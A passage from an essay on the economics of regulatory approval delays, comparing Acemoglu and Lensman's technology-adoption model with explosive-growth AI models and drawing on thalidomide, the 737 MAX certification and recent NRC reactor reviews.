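N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology. The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. On the right, p is the currently believed probability that a disaster is coming, h is the yearly rate at which it arrives if so, and s is the chance of being stuck with the new technology. The bracket is the loss from being stuck for good, discounted to today at rate r. This loss is the old technology's lost output plus the damage beyond what the new technology produces. The damage is d times the new technology's output, and d is above 1, so a stuck sector does more harm than good.

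The growth rate of the new technology, g_N, appears in the last term. The damage grows at the same rate because it is proportional to output. With r at 4%, the present value of the damage is about 71 times the first year's damage if it grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8%. The faster growth makes the damage part of the loss about seven times as large, but doesn't change the rest of the loss or the gain from switching this year.

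Faster improvement also widens the yearly gap between N and O, which favours switching, but this effect is the stronger one only at first. In the example, the safest sectors switch after about 18 years if the new technology's growth rate is 2.6%, and after about 9 years if it is 3.8%. A sector facing damage of three times its output should wait about 35 years in the slower case and 48 in the faster one. Adoption is complete after about 40 years in the slower case and almost 60 in the faster one.

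The result depends on the damage being large. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, even a sector that can't stop using it is better off than if it produced nothing, and faster growth then raises the best rate of adoption. Most approvals are probably closer to this case. Regulators can withdraw a drug or shut down a reactor design, and a better heart drug doesn't become more dangerous in proportion to its value. For AI itself, or for tools that make viruses easier to design, the damage might grow with the benefits.

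The model also can't represent explosive growth at its usual settings. It works only if the discount rate, r, is higher than the growth rate, g_N, because otherwise future output would have infinite value. With a discount rate of 4%, growth of 30% is far above the limit.

Even more important here, Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes that the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so a sector that waits 20 years gets a technology with 20 more years of improvement. In the growth models' reinvestment loop, using the technology funds its improvement. If nobody builds the robot factories, the robots don't get cheaper, and a delay postpones everything that comes after it. Waiting therefore does much more harm in the growth models than in Acemoglu and Lensman's.

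Learning about harms may also require using the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that if people discover harms mainly by using AI, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner, especially if adoption is reversible. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning and add a further reason to go slowly. They argue that waiting gives researchers time to develop protections and legislatures time to pass laws, and that a technology's harms may be harder to fix once it is widely used.

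### What the delay buys

Waiting to approve a drug can prevent harm, as it did with thalidomide. Doctors in many countries prescribed the drug from the late 1950s, often for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. In the United States, the reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking the manufacturer for more evidence, and the harm became clear in other countries before the manufacturer could satisfy her. The United States had only a small number of cases, but waiting revealed the danger only because other countries were already using the drug.

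Weak approval processes can also cause harm and delay. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and the FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

The AI growth models leave out these benefits. In their equations, products are always safe, so approval could only reduce output. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that rules on AI may be prudent, but they ask only whether the rules would prevent explosive growth. A model could include safety by giving each unapproved product a chance of destroying output, as Acemoglu and Lensman do.

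By a rough calculation, if the economy would otherwise grow by 30% a year indefinitely, a general delay that postpones this growth by one year leaves output 23% lower in every later year. Judged by output alone, the delay is worthwhile only if it removes at least a 23% chance of losing everything. At 3% growth, removing a 3% chance is enough. These thresholds are too high for anyone who values lives for their own sake, because the calculation counts a death only as lost output.

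Companies would still be cautious without approval requirements, because they would fear lawsuits. Gans cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law. Some products that approval now delays might instead never be developed.

No one yet knows whether the faster reactor reviews have reduced safety. Senators have asked the NRC about skipped steps, and in November 2026 the agency narrowed the role of its independent safety committee, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). The NRC says applicants must meet the same requirements as before. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that it could take decades of operation to find out whether the shorter reviews missed anything.
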